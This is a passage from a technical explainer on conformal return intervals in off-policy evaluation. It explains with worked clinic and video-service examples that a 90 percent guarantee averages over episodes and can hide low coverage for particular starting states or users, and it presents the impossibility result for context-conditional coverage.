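# What a 90 percent conformal return interval guarantees for a single episode, user or starting state

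## How a conformal return interval is built and what its 90 percent averages over

A conformal return interval is a range that has a stated probability, often 90 percent, of containing the total reward a decision policy will collect in one run. A policy is any rule that maps a situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action, such as a dosing protocol or a robot's controller. Statisticians compute the interval from records of another policy, because the new one has not run yet and trying it may be expensive, dangerous or unethical. Judging a new policy from old data is called off-policy evaluation, and most work in that field estimates the policy's average reward. The interval for a single run comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn the output of any predictive model into a range with a coverage guarantee, without assuming that the model is right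 or that the data follow a particular distribution.

### A clinic with a new dosing rule

Suppose a diabetes clinic sees each patient once a month for a year and chooses between a standard and a higher dose at every visit. An *episode* is one patient's year. The *context*, X, is everything the clinic knows at the first visit, such as age, kidney function and past readings. The *return*, Y, is the total reward over the episode, here the number of days on which the patient's blood sugar stayed in the healthy range. The *behaviour policy* is how the doctors chose doses in the past, which produced the clinic's records. The *target policy* is a new dosing rule that nobody has followed yet.

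The clinic also sets a safety limit of 200 days in range, and returns below it count as unsafe. If Y instead measures an outcome to be minimized, such as days in hospital, high values are dangerous and every comparison with the limit is reversed.

The 90 percent concerns only *misses*, where the return falls outside the interval, and not *violations*, where the return crosses the limit. For one patient the interval might run from 215 to 305 days. If that patient ends the year at 190, the result is both a miss and a violation, while a result of 310 would be a miss but not a violation. For another patient, with an interval from 150 to 240 days, a result of 190 would be a violation but not a miss.

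As records accumulate, a confidence interval for a policy's mean return shrinks towards a single number, but an interval for one episode's return does not, because individual patients still vary as much as before. Papers do not always distinguish between the two. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) introduces its task as learning a policy's expected reward, yet its coverage theorem concerns the sum of rewards in one random episode.

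### Split conformal prediction

We first set aside the new rule and assume that next year's patients receive the same treatment as the patients in the records. The standard procedure for this case has four steps, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) sets out with proofs.

1. Fit a model f on one part of the records, so that f(x) predicts the return of a patient with context x.
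2. Take the other n episodes, the *calibration data*, and give each a *score* s(X, Y) that measures how badly its return disagrees with the prediction. The simplest score is the absolute error |Y − f(X)|.
3. Choose a miss rate α, here 0.1. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q. With 999 calibration episodes, q is the 900th smallest score.
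4. For a new patient with context x, the interval consists of every value y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

When the score is the absolute error, the last step gives the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. If the model predicts 260 days and q, the 900th score, is 45 days, the interval is 215 to 305 days.

The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the calibration episodes and the new one leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores (the 999 calibration scores and its own). Ties complicate this slightly but never lower the coverage. The new score therefore has a 90 percent chance of ranking among the lowest 900, which happens exactly when the patient's return falls inside the interval. The "+1" in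 the third step counts the new patient.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model produces large scores and therefore a wide interval, but coverage is still at least 90 percent. If there are no ties, coverage also exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1). However, the clinic must fix the score before it uses the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise in which an analyst fits two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration episodes. The guarantee then no longer holds, even if the patients are exchangeable.

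The method treats each whole episode as one unit, so the twelve visits within one patient's year can depend on each other however strongly, provided that different patients are exchangeable. It computes a single number q from all patients pooled. Taufiq, Zhang and others use a more flexible score, which measures how far Y falls outside estimated lower and upper quantiles of the return. Interval widths then vary from patient to patient, but every patient's interval still gets the same correction q at both ends.

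### Changing the policy

When the clinic adopts the new rule, the mix of patients (the distribution of X) stays the same, but patients with a given context will tend to have different outcomes over the year, so the distribution of Y given X changes. The new patient's score is then no longer equally likely to take any rank, and the argument above fails.

Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, repaired it with importance weights. (A contextual bandit is the simplest kind of episode, with one decision and one outcome.) The weight of a context and return is the ratio

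w(x, y) = P(y given x, under the target policy) / P(y given x, under the behaviour policy).

Suppose, for simplicity, that patients with the same context each face a single dosing decision, and that a good year has probability 0.6 on the higher dose and 0.3 on the standard dose. The doctors gave the higher dose to 20 percent of these patients, and the new rule gives it to 50 percent. The overall probability of a good year was therefore 0.36 under the doctors and will be 0.45 under the rule, so a good year in the records gets weight 0.45/0.36 = 1.25. A bad year gets weight 0.55/0.64, or about 0.86.

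Only the third step of the recipe changes. For a candidate return y, let W be the sum of the calibration episodes' weights and the new episode's weight, w(x, y). Each calibration score gets probability equal to its episode's weight divided by W, and a score of infinity gets the remaining w(x, y)/W. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative probability reaches 1 − α, and the interval includes y if s(x, y) is at most that threshold. Since w(x, y) depends on y, the threshold does too, so Taufiq and colleagues recompute it over a grid of candidate returns.

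Placing the unseen score's mass at infinity does not change whether the interval covers that score, because a score lies at or below the quantile of a list that includes it exactly when it lies at or below the quantile of the same list with that score replaced by infinity.

Reweighting restores the guarantee by accounting for how likely each record is to be the new patient's. Suppose we have all n+1 records, including the new patient's, but don't know which is which. If the policy had stayed the same, each record would be equally likely to be the new one. After the change, each record's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight, which is larger for returns that the target policy makes more likely. Given the set of records, the weighted quantile is therefore at or above the new score with probability at least 1 − α. Averaging over possible sets gives the theorem of Taufiq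 and colleagues: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the interval and the new episode follows the target policy.

The theorem holds under three conditions. The new rule must not be able to produce returns that were impossible under the old one. The doctors must not have acted on anything that affected the outcome but was absent from the records, such as how frail a patient looked. The weights must also be exact, which they almost never are outside a simulation.

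For estimated weights ŵ, Taufiq and colleagues prove a weaker bound:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Δ_w, with Δ_w = ½ E|ŵ(X, Y) − w(X, Y)|.

The expectation E is over episodes under the behaviour policy, after scaling ŵ so that its mean is 1. The proof uses a hypothetical population for which ŵ would be the correct weight. Intervals built with ŵ are fully valid for that population. Δ_w is the total variation distance between it and the real population, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Covering the return is an event, so its probability can drop by at most Δ_w. In the dosing example, suppose the clinic puts the higher dose's chance of a good year at 0.8 when the truth is 0.6. Then Δ_w is about 0.058, and the guaranteed coverage falls from 90 to about 84 percent. Actual coverage may well be higher, since this is a worst case. Computing Δ_w requires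 the true weights, so the clinic cannot calculate its own loss of coverage from the records.

Taufiq and colleagues estimate the weights from a model of outcomes given context and action, which brings back some of the modelling that conformal prediction was meant to avoid. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, object to this and select records instead. A naive selection would draw an action from the new rule for each old record and keep the record if the doctor chose the same action. In the example, the standard-dose records kept would be 40 percent of all records and the higher-dose records kept would be 10 percent, which is still the doctors' four-to-one mix. Zhang and colleagues instead draw from an auxiliary policy whose probabilities are proportional to the ratio of target to behaviour probabilities, here 0.2 for the standard dose and 0.8 for the higher one.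 The records kept for each dose are then 16 percent of all records, an even split, as under the new rule. The share of records kept differs between contexts, so a weight is still needed, but it depends only on the context and the behaviour policy. In a randomised study the investigators know the behaviour policy, and coverage is then at least 1 − α at any sample size. When they have to estimate the policy, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many records.

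### How much data the weights leave

Uneven weights make a set of episodes less informative. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted episodes that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. With equal weights it is n. If 950 of 1,000 episodes have weight 0.1 and the other 50 have weight 18.1, the effective sample size is 61.

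Long episodes make this much worse. For one complete course of treatment, the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies is a product with one factor per visit, the probability of the chosen dose under the new rule divided by its probability under the old. The patient's own responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel. If the 20-versus-50 percent gap from the example recurs at each of twelve visits, weighting by these products gives 1,000 episodes an expected effective size of roughly five. Selection leaves even less data, because only 32 percent of records pass at each visit and about one in a million remains after twelve. Zhang and colleagues call this problem by its usual name, the "curse of horizon", and reduce it with a variant that weights every record by its chance of selection.

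Weights on returns vary less than weights on whole courses because each one is an average. Foffano and colleagues, who extend the method to episodes with many decisions, add up the probabilities of all courses that start at x and end with total y under each policy, and define w(x, y) as the ratio of the two sums. This amounts to averaging the products over every course with the same total. In the single-decision example, the effective sample size is 64 percent of n with weights on actions and about 97 percent with weights on returns. Weights on returns again require a model of outcomes, now for a whole sequence of visits, and the model's errors contribute to Δ_w. The construction also needs finished episodes, because nobody observes a full return in a process that never ends. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) addresses this obstacle, among others, by combining conformal prediction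 with models of the return's whole distribution.

The coverage theorem holds for any n, so a small effective sample size does not break it. It does degrade the intervals, which in the extreme case become infinite. This happens when the new episode's share of the total weight exceeds α. The calibration scores then hold less than 1 − α of the weight, so the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α only at infinity, and every score passes. At α = 0.1, the intervals become infinite once the new episode's weight exceeds one ninth of the sum of the calibration weights. With equal weights, that means fewer than nine calibration episodes.

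If the weight depends on the context alone, as in the selection method of Zhang and colleagues, the interval then contains every number, which for the clinic means anything from 0 to 365 days. If the weight also depends on y, only candidate returns with very large weights are included automatically, so the set can stay bounded on one side or even have gaps. Either way, the clinic learns little about this patient. An infinite interval always contains the true return, so patients who get one count as covered in the 90 percent.

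### Four probabilities that share a name

"Coverage" always means the probability that the interval contains the return, but calculations of it differ in which quantities they hold fixed and which they average over. Here, D is the calibration data and C is the interval rule built from D. We treat the fitted model as given.

| Coverage | Probability | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y ∈ C(X)) | nothing further | D, X and Y |
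| Context-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) given X = x) | one context x | D and Y |
| Group-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) given X ∈ G) | a group G of contexts | D, X within G, and Y |
| Calibration-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) given D) | one calibration set D | X and Y |

In the clinic, marginal coverage is how often the interval would hold if many clinics each drew their own records, built their own intervals and then treated one random patient. Context-conditional coverage is the rate among patients who match one description, such as 71-year-olds with weak kidneys and a particular history of readings. Group-conditional coverage is the average rate within a group, such as everyone over 70. Calibration-conditional coverage is the rate this clinic would see if it used the intervals built from its one set of records on an endless stream of patients. That rate depends on luck, since another draw of records would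 have given another q.

Marginal coverage is an average of each of the others. It is the mean of context-conditional coverage over the patient mix, the mean of group-conditional coverage over groups that together make up the population (weighted by their size), and the mean of calibration-conditional coverage over possible sets of records. The theorems above bound this mean and nothing beneath it. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, make the point as a criticism of earlier return intervals: once the data or the context is fixed, they can systematically cover too little. (Wan and colleagues call context-conditional coverage "object conditional" and calibration-conditional coverage "training conditional"; Angelopoulos and colleagues write "test-conditional" for the former.)

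The 90 percent is also an average over a particular mix of patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that coverage in every context would carry over to any other mix. Because marginal coverage does not, the first clinic's 90 percent guarantee does not apply to a second clinic with older patients without further weighting.

Taufiq and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee holds marginally in X, not for a given X = x. Zhang and colleagues' wording is easier to misread. Their abstract describes intervals for a policy's return "starting from any initial state" and an approach that "focuses on the individual effect", and they motivate it with precision medicine, where a doctor wants to know each patient's outcome. But their two coverage theorems, one for large samples and one for a known behaviour policy, bound P(Y ∈ C(X)) with the new patient's X drawn at random from the population,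 so the coverage is an average over initial states.

The interval's endpoints depend on the patient's context, and the method produces a pair of endpoints for any initial state, but the 90 percent coverage is an average over the population. Coverage of 99 percent for four fifths of the patients and 54 percent for the remaining fifth satisfies the theorem, because the average is exactly 90 percent. A doctor looking at one patient's interval cannot tell from it which group the patient belongs to.

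## How misses gather in particular starting states and users

An average of 90 percent limits how often the intervals can miss any one group, but only if the group is large. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the contexts and has miss rate m, while everyone else has miss rate r. The marginal guarantee then requires

p·m + (1 − p)·r ≤ α.

Since r cannot be negative, m is at most α/p. It is also a probability, so

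m ≤ min(1, α/p).

At α = 0.1, a group containing half of the clinic's patients can have a miss rate of up to 20 percent. The maximum is 50 percent for a group containing a fifth of the patients and 100 percent for one containing a tenth, so the guarantee doesn't limit the miss rate in groups of a tenth or smaller. If the clinic has estimated its importance weights, the theorem allows an average miss rate of α + Δ_w, which raises the maximum for a group containing a fraction p of the patients to (α + Δ_w)/p.

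In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) audit forecasts of Alzheimer's disease and give an equivalent bound on the shortfall in the group's coverage. Their bound is α(1 − p)/p, which is α/p minus the target miss rate of α.

Ordinary split conformal prediction can come very close to this ceiling. Suppose the model's errors for one tenth of the patients are always larger than its errors for anyone else. With 999 calibration episodes, roughly the top 100 scores belong to that group, and the threshold q is the 900th smallest score, which falls near the boundary between the group and everyone else. In some draws of the calibration episodes, q lands just inside that group's scores, so the group's coverage averages about 4 percent rather than zero. It falls towards zero as the number of calibration episodes grows, while average coverage across all patients stays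 at 90 percent.

Split conformal coverage barely exceeds its target, so 90 percent intervals miss close to 10 percent of returns overall. If the miss rate is lower than this overall rate for some starting states or users, it must be higher for others.

Consider a video service with 1,000 users and 100 episodes per user, where the intervals miss 10,000 of the 100,000 returns. The misses might be spread evenly, with 10 per user, or the intervals might miss every return for 100 users and none for the other 900. Coverage is 90 percent in both cases. With this much data per user, the service could easily distinguish the two cases. If every episode had an independent 10 percent chance of a miss, almost all users would have between 2 and 19 misses, and nobody would have 100.

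The clinic is in a worse position because each patient contributes only one year. If each of the 1,000 users contributed one episode, about 100 of those episodes would be misses under either pattern. With such data, an analyst can look for concentration only by grouping people by features recorded at the start, and has to choose the right features.

### Noise that differs between starting states

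The simplest cause needs no mistake by anyone. Suppose the model's prediction is right on average for every patient, and actual returns scatter around it with a normal distribution. In units of ten days, the standard deviation is 1 for 90 percent of patients and 5 for the remaining 10 percent, whose blood sugar is harder to control. With one half-width h for everybody and unlimited calibration data, h solves

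0.9·P(|Z| ≤ h) + 0.1·P(|Z| ≤ h/5) = 0.9,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The solution is about 2.1, or 21 days. It covers 96.4 percent of the stable patients' returns and 32.5 percent of the volatile patients' returns.

Covering 90 percent of episodes in each group would take a half-width of 1.6 for the stable patients and 8.2 for the volatile patients. The common width is slightly wider than the stable group needs and about a quarter of what the volatile group needs. The volatile patients, a tenth of the total, have about two thirds of all the misses. If the service's 1,000 users split in the same way, the 900 stable users would average 3.6 misses per 100 episodes and the 100 volatile users would average 67.5.

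More data would not change these figures, since the calculation assumes unlimited data. Extra volatility in the small group would not widen the intervals much either. If its standard deviation were 50 instead of 5, the common half-width would rise only to 2.8, and the group's coverage would fall to about 4.5 percent. Recalibrating the two groups separately would remove the problem if the clinic knew which group each person belonged to. A score built on estimated quantiles would reduce the problem to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

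Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in patients. Their models used one baseline visit to forecast several markers of Alzheimer's disease 12, 24 and 48 months ahead. A visit counted as covered only if every marker fell inside its band. In a cohort of 400 people, bands calibrated at the 90 percent level on everyone together covered 90.6 percent of men's visits but 82.5 percent of visits by the patients with the most severe dementia.

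The second figure comes from only 40 visits, of which 33 were covered and 36 would have met the target, so chance could explain it. The pooled results from two cohorts and two forecasting models are stronger evidence. In groups at high genetic or clinical risk, coverage fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Groups defined by sex, age, education or race met the target on average, although people aged 80 and over fell about 5 points short. Among the larger groups, coverage was lower where the group's own errors had a heavier tail than the pooled errors (correlation −0.83), as unequal noise should produce.

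The paper's headline count, under-coverage in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target level, is less useful here because it cannot describe the pooled band alone. The paper defines under-coverage as coverage more than one point below target, and by that criterion its results table shows the pooled band under-covering in fewer than 57 combinations.

### Model error where the records are thin

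A model can also be wrong by different amounts for different patients, and it tends to be most wrong where it had few examples. A change of policy makes this more likely. If the doctors rarely gave the higher dose to patients with weak kidneys and the new rule often will, the records contain few examples of the year of treatment these patients are about to have, or of the states it leads to, even if such patients are common at the first visit.

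Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for everyone, but the model predicts 3 units (30 days) too many for one tenth of patients. If all intervals have the same half-width, it must be about 2.24 to cover 90 percent of returns on average. These intervals cover 97.5 percent of the other patients' returns but only about 22 percent of the returns in this tenth. Calibration pools this tenth's large errors with everyone else's, so it widens all the intervals modestly.

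The usual quantile-based score has a related weakness. It takes its quantiles from returns under the behaviour policy and corrects both ends equally, so the interval stays centred on those returns. Foffano and colleagues raise this as a reason for needlessly long intervals. The old centre is still about right for patients whose treatment hardly changes, but returns move away from it for those whose treatment changes most, so an interval with the same correction for everyone is more likely to miss their returns. These may well be the patients whose outcomes the clinic most wants to know before it adopts the rule.

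### Weight error in a small group

The guarantee's allowance for wrong weights, Δ_w, is itself an average over contexts. Divide the patients into groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

Δ_w = p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + …, where Δⱼ = ½ E[ |ŵ(X, Y) − w(X, Y)| given that X is in group j ].

Suppose the weights are exact for 98 percent of patients, and Δⱼ is 0.5 for the other 2 percent. The total is 0.01, so the guaranteed average falls from 90 to 89 percent. But for the small group, coverage calculated from the estimated weights can be wrong by as much as 50 percentage points, provided that those weights average 1 within the group.

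The milder error in the earlier dosing example lowered the guarantee by about 6 points when it applied to every patient. If the clinic made that error for only one patient in twenty, the guaranteed average would drop by 0.3 points. In general, a total of Δ_w allows an error of up to Δ_w/p in a group with share p, by the same arithmetic that gave α/p.

Weights are hardest to estimate where data are scarce. Foffano and colleagues estimate the weight for each pair of starting state and return by averaging probability ratios over the training episodes with that pair. Their bound on Δ_w shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes for the least observed pair and grows with the largest ratio a single episode can have.

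In their experiment, a simulated shop orders stock for 20 or 40 days. For the target policy that chooses at random least often, the largest ratio works out at about 450 over 20 days and about 200,000 over 40. Even at 20 days, their inequality would require tens of millions of training episodes for every pair to guarantee each weight to within 0.1. This is a worst-case bound and real errors are probably far smaller, but it gives a clinic no practical assurance about its rarest patients.

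Taufiq and colleagues simulated coverage when the two policies seldom choose the same actions. Both policies drew continuous actions from normal distributions with standard deviation 1, and the researchers moved the target policy's mean up to 2.5 away from the behaviour policy's. With estimated weights, coverage stayed near 90 percent for moderate shifts but fell below it for the largest ones. With the true weights, it did not fall below 90 percent, although the intervals became conservative. The loss of coverage therefore came from estimating the weights rather than from the shift itself.

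The policies in that simulation differed by the same amount in every context. In a clinic, by contrast, the doctors and the new rule would agree about most patients and disagree sharply about a few. Large weight errors would then be confined to those few patients and would barely affect the average.

### Misses on the unsafe side

A two-sided guarantee does not control whether misses fall above or below the interval. The clinic worries about too few days in range, so only returns below the interval are harmful. Ninety percent coverage allows all of the 10 percent that miss to fall there.

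The optimistic model in the example predicts 30 days too many for a tenth of patients, so nearly all of that group's misses are returns below the interval. Across all patients, 8.9 percent of returns fall below the interval and 1.1 percent fall above it.

Foffano and colleagues control misses below and above the interval separately, using a *double-quantile score*. Let q_lo(x) and q_hi(x) be the model's estimated lower and upper quantiles of the return Y. The usual method takes the larger of the shortfall q_lo(X) − Y and the excess Y − q_hi(X) as its score and finds one threshold for it. The double-quantile method finds a separate threshold for each.

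1. Compute the shortfall and the excess for every calibration episode and keep them in two separate lists.
2. Find the weighted 1 − α/2 quantile of each list, which at α = 0.1 is the 95th percentile.
3. Include a candidate return y for a new context x if its shortfall is at most the first threshold and its excess is at most the second.

Each list separately satisfies the conditions of the coverage theorem with miss rate α/2. The probability that a return falls below the interval is therefore at most 5 percent, as is the probability that it falls above, for a total of at most 10 percent. With estimated weights, the bound on each side becomes α/2 + Δ_w.

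The method can be applied to the optimistic model by using its single prediction for both quantiles. The resulting interval runs from 3.0 units below the prediction to 1.6 above, and its total width rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. Low-side misses fall from 8.9 to 5 percent of all episodes, and coverage in the badly predicted tenth rises from 22 to about 51 percent.

This is a real improvement with almost no drawback, but the cap is still an average over contexts. A group with share p can have a low-side miss rate of up to min(1, α/(2p)), which is 50 percent for a tenth of the patients and 100 percent for a twentieth. In the example, the group that makes up a tenth of the patients has a low-side miss rate of 49 percent, almost the maximum. The method also doesn't help with the volatile patients in the first example, whose misses already split evenly between the two sides. A clinic that uses the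 new rule only for patients whose interval has a lower end above the safety limit should therefore not treat 5 percent as each patient's risk.

### What the experiments on return intervals measured

Four papers on return intervals tested their methods at a 90 percent target. All four report average coverage close to 90 percent, but none reports coverage by starting state among its main results.

Taufiq and colleagues first used synthetic data. Each episode had one feature x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, and one of four actions, numbered 1 to 4. The return was the action's number times x, plus noise with standard deviation 1. They used 1,000 training and 5,000 calibration episodes and repeated the experiment ten times. With weights, average coverage was 90 or 91 percent for all three target policies, one of which was identical to the behaviour policy. Without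 weights, coverage fell to 87 and then 85 percent as the target policy differed more from the behaviour policy.

Because the action is random and multiplies x, the return's standard deviation is 1 at x = 0 and about 6 at x = 6. Noise this unequal can hide misses that gather at particular values of x. The paper plots the intervals against x for one run, and they lie much closer to the ideal intervals than those of the competing methods do. That is encouraging, and it is the closest any of the four papers comes to showing how coverage varies with context. But a plot of endpoints does not give a coverage rate, and the table of results averages over x.

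A test on real data used Microsoft's ranking dataset, which holds relevance scores from 0 to 4 for websites recommended to users. The policy chose one of five websites for each user, and the method predicted a set of plausible scores. Average coverage was between 89 and 91 percent for five target policies. On six other datasets, converted from classification problems, average coverage was between 90 and 95 percent.

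The appendix breaks the ranking results down further, by outcome rather than by user. Overall coverage was 89.6 percent, but it was 95.0 percent among cases with the top relevance score and only 52.6 percent where the true score was 1. Cases below the top score made up 22 percent of the test data and about 62 percent of the misses. Using a separate threshold for each score raised coverage above 92 percent in every group and to 94.1 percent overall.

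These figures show that misses can gather where the outcome is poor, which matters for safety, but they are weaker evidence about whether misses gather among particular users. Coverage split by outcome would look uneven even if it were exactly 90 percent in every context, because the misses within each context are the outcomes with the worst scores there. An operator also could not have used this split to decide which users' intervals to trust, because the outcome is unknown when the episode begins.

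Zhang and colleagues used the largest real dataset, which came from an online experiment on a short-video platform with two million daily active users. The company wanted to know which users should see a pop-up recommending the search function, and the return was how often a user then searched. The researchers used half of the data to learn a policy and the other half to evaluate it, with ten-fold cross-validation. Average coverage for four variants of the method was 91.0, 90.5, 89.6 and 90.4 percent.

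The return in this case was highly heavy-tailed, with a few users searching far more than the rest, and the features included each user's past use of the app and of search. The intervals may not have covered heavy searchers as often as occasional ones. Even with average coverage of about 90 percent, they could consistently miss the same tenth of users, which would be 200,000 people out of two million.

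The same question applies to their simulations. In the single-decision example, the standard deviation of the noise ranges from 1 to 10 depending on the context and the action. Each simulation used 10,000 test points, enough to estimate coverage in many regions of the feature space, but the plotted results are averages over all of them.

Foffano and colleagues tested episodes with many decisions, using a simulated shop that can hold up to 10 items. Each day, a policy chooses how many items to buy before the demand is known. The behaviour policy followed an optimal ordering rule 60 percent of the time and otherwise ordered at random, and the target policies ordered at random between 15 and 65 percent of the time. For horizons of 20 and 40 days, they averaged the results over 30 runs with 2,000 test starting states in each.

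Coverage is reported only as curves. The conformal methods did better than a baseline that estimates quantiles separately for each starting state and has no coverage guarantee. The baseline's coverage fell quickly as the policies became more different, and fastest at 40 days. At 20 days, the usual score and the new scores all kept 90 percent coverage, but the new scores did so with shorter intervals.

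Coverage by starting state would have been easy to report here. The starting state is the stock on the first day, which has eleven possible values. If the starting stocks were evenly spread, 30 runs of 2,000 test points would give more than 5,000 points for each value.

The 2025 paper *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, by Gan and co-authors, uses absolute error as its score, so every starting state gets an interval of the same width, as in the two-group example above. This makes it more important to check whether misses gather in particular states. They chose the score for simplicity and note that their framework accepts others. They ran 50 repetitions with 310 test points each, on a two-state problem and on one with continuous states, and their plots show coverage near 90 percent. In the two-state problem the reward noise is the same in both states, so a common width probably does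 little harm there. They motivate their work with the worry that a treatment policy can look beneficial on average and still hide adverse effects in some patients. Their main coverage results would not reveal whether the intervals similarly cover well on average but miss too often in some starting states.

These experiments confirm that the methods achieve the promised average coverage, including under a change of policy, but they do not show how evenly that coverage is spread. This is easy to measure from test data. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage* (2025) bases its method on how misses are distributed across test cases, and looks for a low-dimensional variable that indicates whether the standard prediction set will cover too much or too little.

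In image classification, average coverage can be high while coverage for some classes is far lower. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tests vision-language models, which match pictures to written labels, and uses conformal prediction to turn each model's output into a set of plausible labels. On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, average coverage was about 86 percent, but coverage in the worst class was close to zero. Between 10 and 12 percent of classes fell below a floor that allows for chance variation in finite samples, so the problem was not limited to one unlucky class.

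The comparison with the clinic is limited because the test images came from a different population than the calibration images, which breaks the assumption behind even the average guarantee. It is also limited because a class is an outcome, as in the ranking data. But a picture mostly determines its class, so splitting by class here is close to splitting by context. The failing classes tended to be those that the models classified poorly in the new setting. None of the paper's diagnostics on the original data predicted the failure.

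## Why coverage at every starting state cannot be promised without assumptions

The uneven coverage in these examples had identifiable causes, such as unequal noise, a biased model or inaccurate weights. But any method that guarantees 90 percent coverage at every starting state, whatever the patients are like, produces useless intervals. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved a version of this result in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk (2012) used their idea to prove another in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*.

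### The theorem

Let C be any rule that turns n logged episodes and a new context x into a set of returns. It need not be a conformal method. Call C *valid at every context* if

P(Y ∈ C(X) given X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution of episodes and almost every context x. This is context-conditional coverage. "Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. "Every distribution" means that the guarantee rests on no assumption about how returns depend on contexts.

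Angelopoulos and colleagues state the theorem for distributions in which no single context has positive probability. Contexts that include a continuous measurement, such as an exact blood-sugar level, are of this kind. If C is valid at every context, then under any such distribution

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every context x and every return y.

Only the logged episodes are random here, and y can be any return, however implausible. If the model predicts 260 days in range for a patient, a valid 90 percent rule must still include each of 0 and 365 days with probability at least 0.9.

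A rule that ignores the records meets this bound exactly. It outputs the set of all possible returns with probability 0.9 and the empty set with probability 0.1. It therefore covers every patient's return 90 percent of the time but gives the clinic no information. By the theorem, any valid rule includes each possible return at least as often as this one does.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a rule that is valid under every distribution is uninformative under every distribution without repeated contexts, including the well-behaved ones. Such a rule therefore cannot give narrow intervals for well-behaved patients and very wide ones only where returns vary erratically.

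### The proof

The following argument, a simplified form of Vovk's, assumes for now that the new patient receives the same treatment as the patients in the records.

1. Let P be the true distribution and y any return. Since no single context has positive probability, we can divide the contexts into regions that each have probability at most ε, however small ε is. Call one of these regions E.
2. Define an altered distribution Q. Contexts are distributed as under P, and so are returns outside E. Inside E, every return equals y.
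3. The rule is valid under every distribution, so it is valid under Q. A new patient in E is certain to have return y, which means that coverage at x is simply the probability that C(x) contains y. Under Q, this probability is therefore at least 1 − α for almost every x in E.
4. The rule depends on the n logged episodes. Records from P and Q have the same distribution except when at least one episode has a context in E, and the probability of that is at most nε. Going back from Q to P can therefore lower the probability that C(x) contains y by at most nε, so under P it is at least 1 − α − nε.
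5. The same argument works in every region, so the bound holds for almost every context. Since ε can be as small as we like, the term nε disappears.

With 999 logged episodes and a region that contains one patient in a million, nε is about 0.001, so a valid 90 percent rule must include any given return with probability at least 0.899. The clinic has almost certainly never treated a patient from that region, so it cannot rule out from its records that every such patient would spend the whole year out of range, or the whole year in range.

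More records do not help, because for any n there are regions small enough to have escaped notice. (If the clinic also fits its model on logged episodes, n has to include those as well.)

Angelopoulos and colleagues use a slightly different alteration, giving probability ε to the single pair (x, y). This yields the result for every context instead of almost every context, but it changes the mix of patients. Vovk's alteration keeps the mix the same, so his version shows that knowing exactly how common each kind of patient is would not help a clinic here.

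### Consequences for returns

The expected length of C(x) is the probability that it contains y, integrated over all possible returns y. If returns lie between 0 and 100, C(x) contains each value with probability at least 0.9, so its expected length is at least 90.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) proves this bound separately for each starting state that has zero probability but lies in the support of the context distribution. A rule therefore cannot make up for a wide interval at one such state with a narrow interval at another. In the clinic, where a return is a whole number from 0 to 365, a valid rule would have to include on average at least 329 of the 366 possible values for each patient.

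The proof treats a prediction set as a collection of hypothesis tests. For each candidate return y, the rule tests whether the pair (x, y) is compatible with the records, and leaves y out if the test rejects it. If y is drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, a short interval at x means that the test rejects most draws. But no record has exactly the context x, so the records cannot rule out that returns at x really are uniform. The rule must be valid in that case too, so the test may reject these draws at most 10 percent of the time. The interval therefore excludes on average at most 10 of the 100 units.

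When returns are unbounded, a valid 90 percent rule includes on average at least 0.9L of any window of length L on the number line. Since L can be as large as we like, the expected length is infinite.

The set is usually infinite, so the infinite average length does not come from a few enormous intervals. A set of length at most a leaves out at least L − a of the window of length L, while the average amount left out is at most 0.1L. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a set that short is at most 0.1L/(L − a), which approaches 0.1 as L grows. The set therefore has infinite length with probability at least 0.9. Vovk notes that this bound cannot be raised, because the rule that ignores the records gives an infinite set with probability exactly 0.9.

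Any method with useful intervals must therefore fall short of 90 percent at some contexts under some distribution, but that may not be the distribution of a particular clinic's patients. If the model's errors have the same distribution at every context, ordinary split conformal prediction covers at least 90 percent of returns at each one. The method does not guarantee that the errors meet this condition, so the clinic would have to assume it or find evidence for it.

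### Why known action probabilities do not help

In off-policy prediction, the clinic may know more than the theorem assumes. It knows the new dosing rule because it wrote it, and it also knows the behaviour policy if the records come from a randomised study. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, this knowledge guarantees average coverage at any sample size, so one might expect it to help at individual contexts too.

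However, action probabilities describe how doses depend on the patient's condition, and the proof changes how the year turns out after the doses. Suppose that patients in the small region E end the year with y days in range whatever doses they receive. Both policies still choose doses with the same probabilities as before, and the mix of patients is unchanged. The overlap condition is not broken either, because both policies lead to y with certainty, so the importance weight for these patients is 1.

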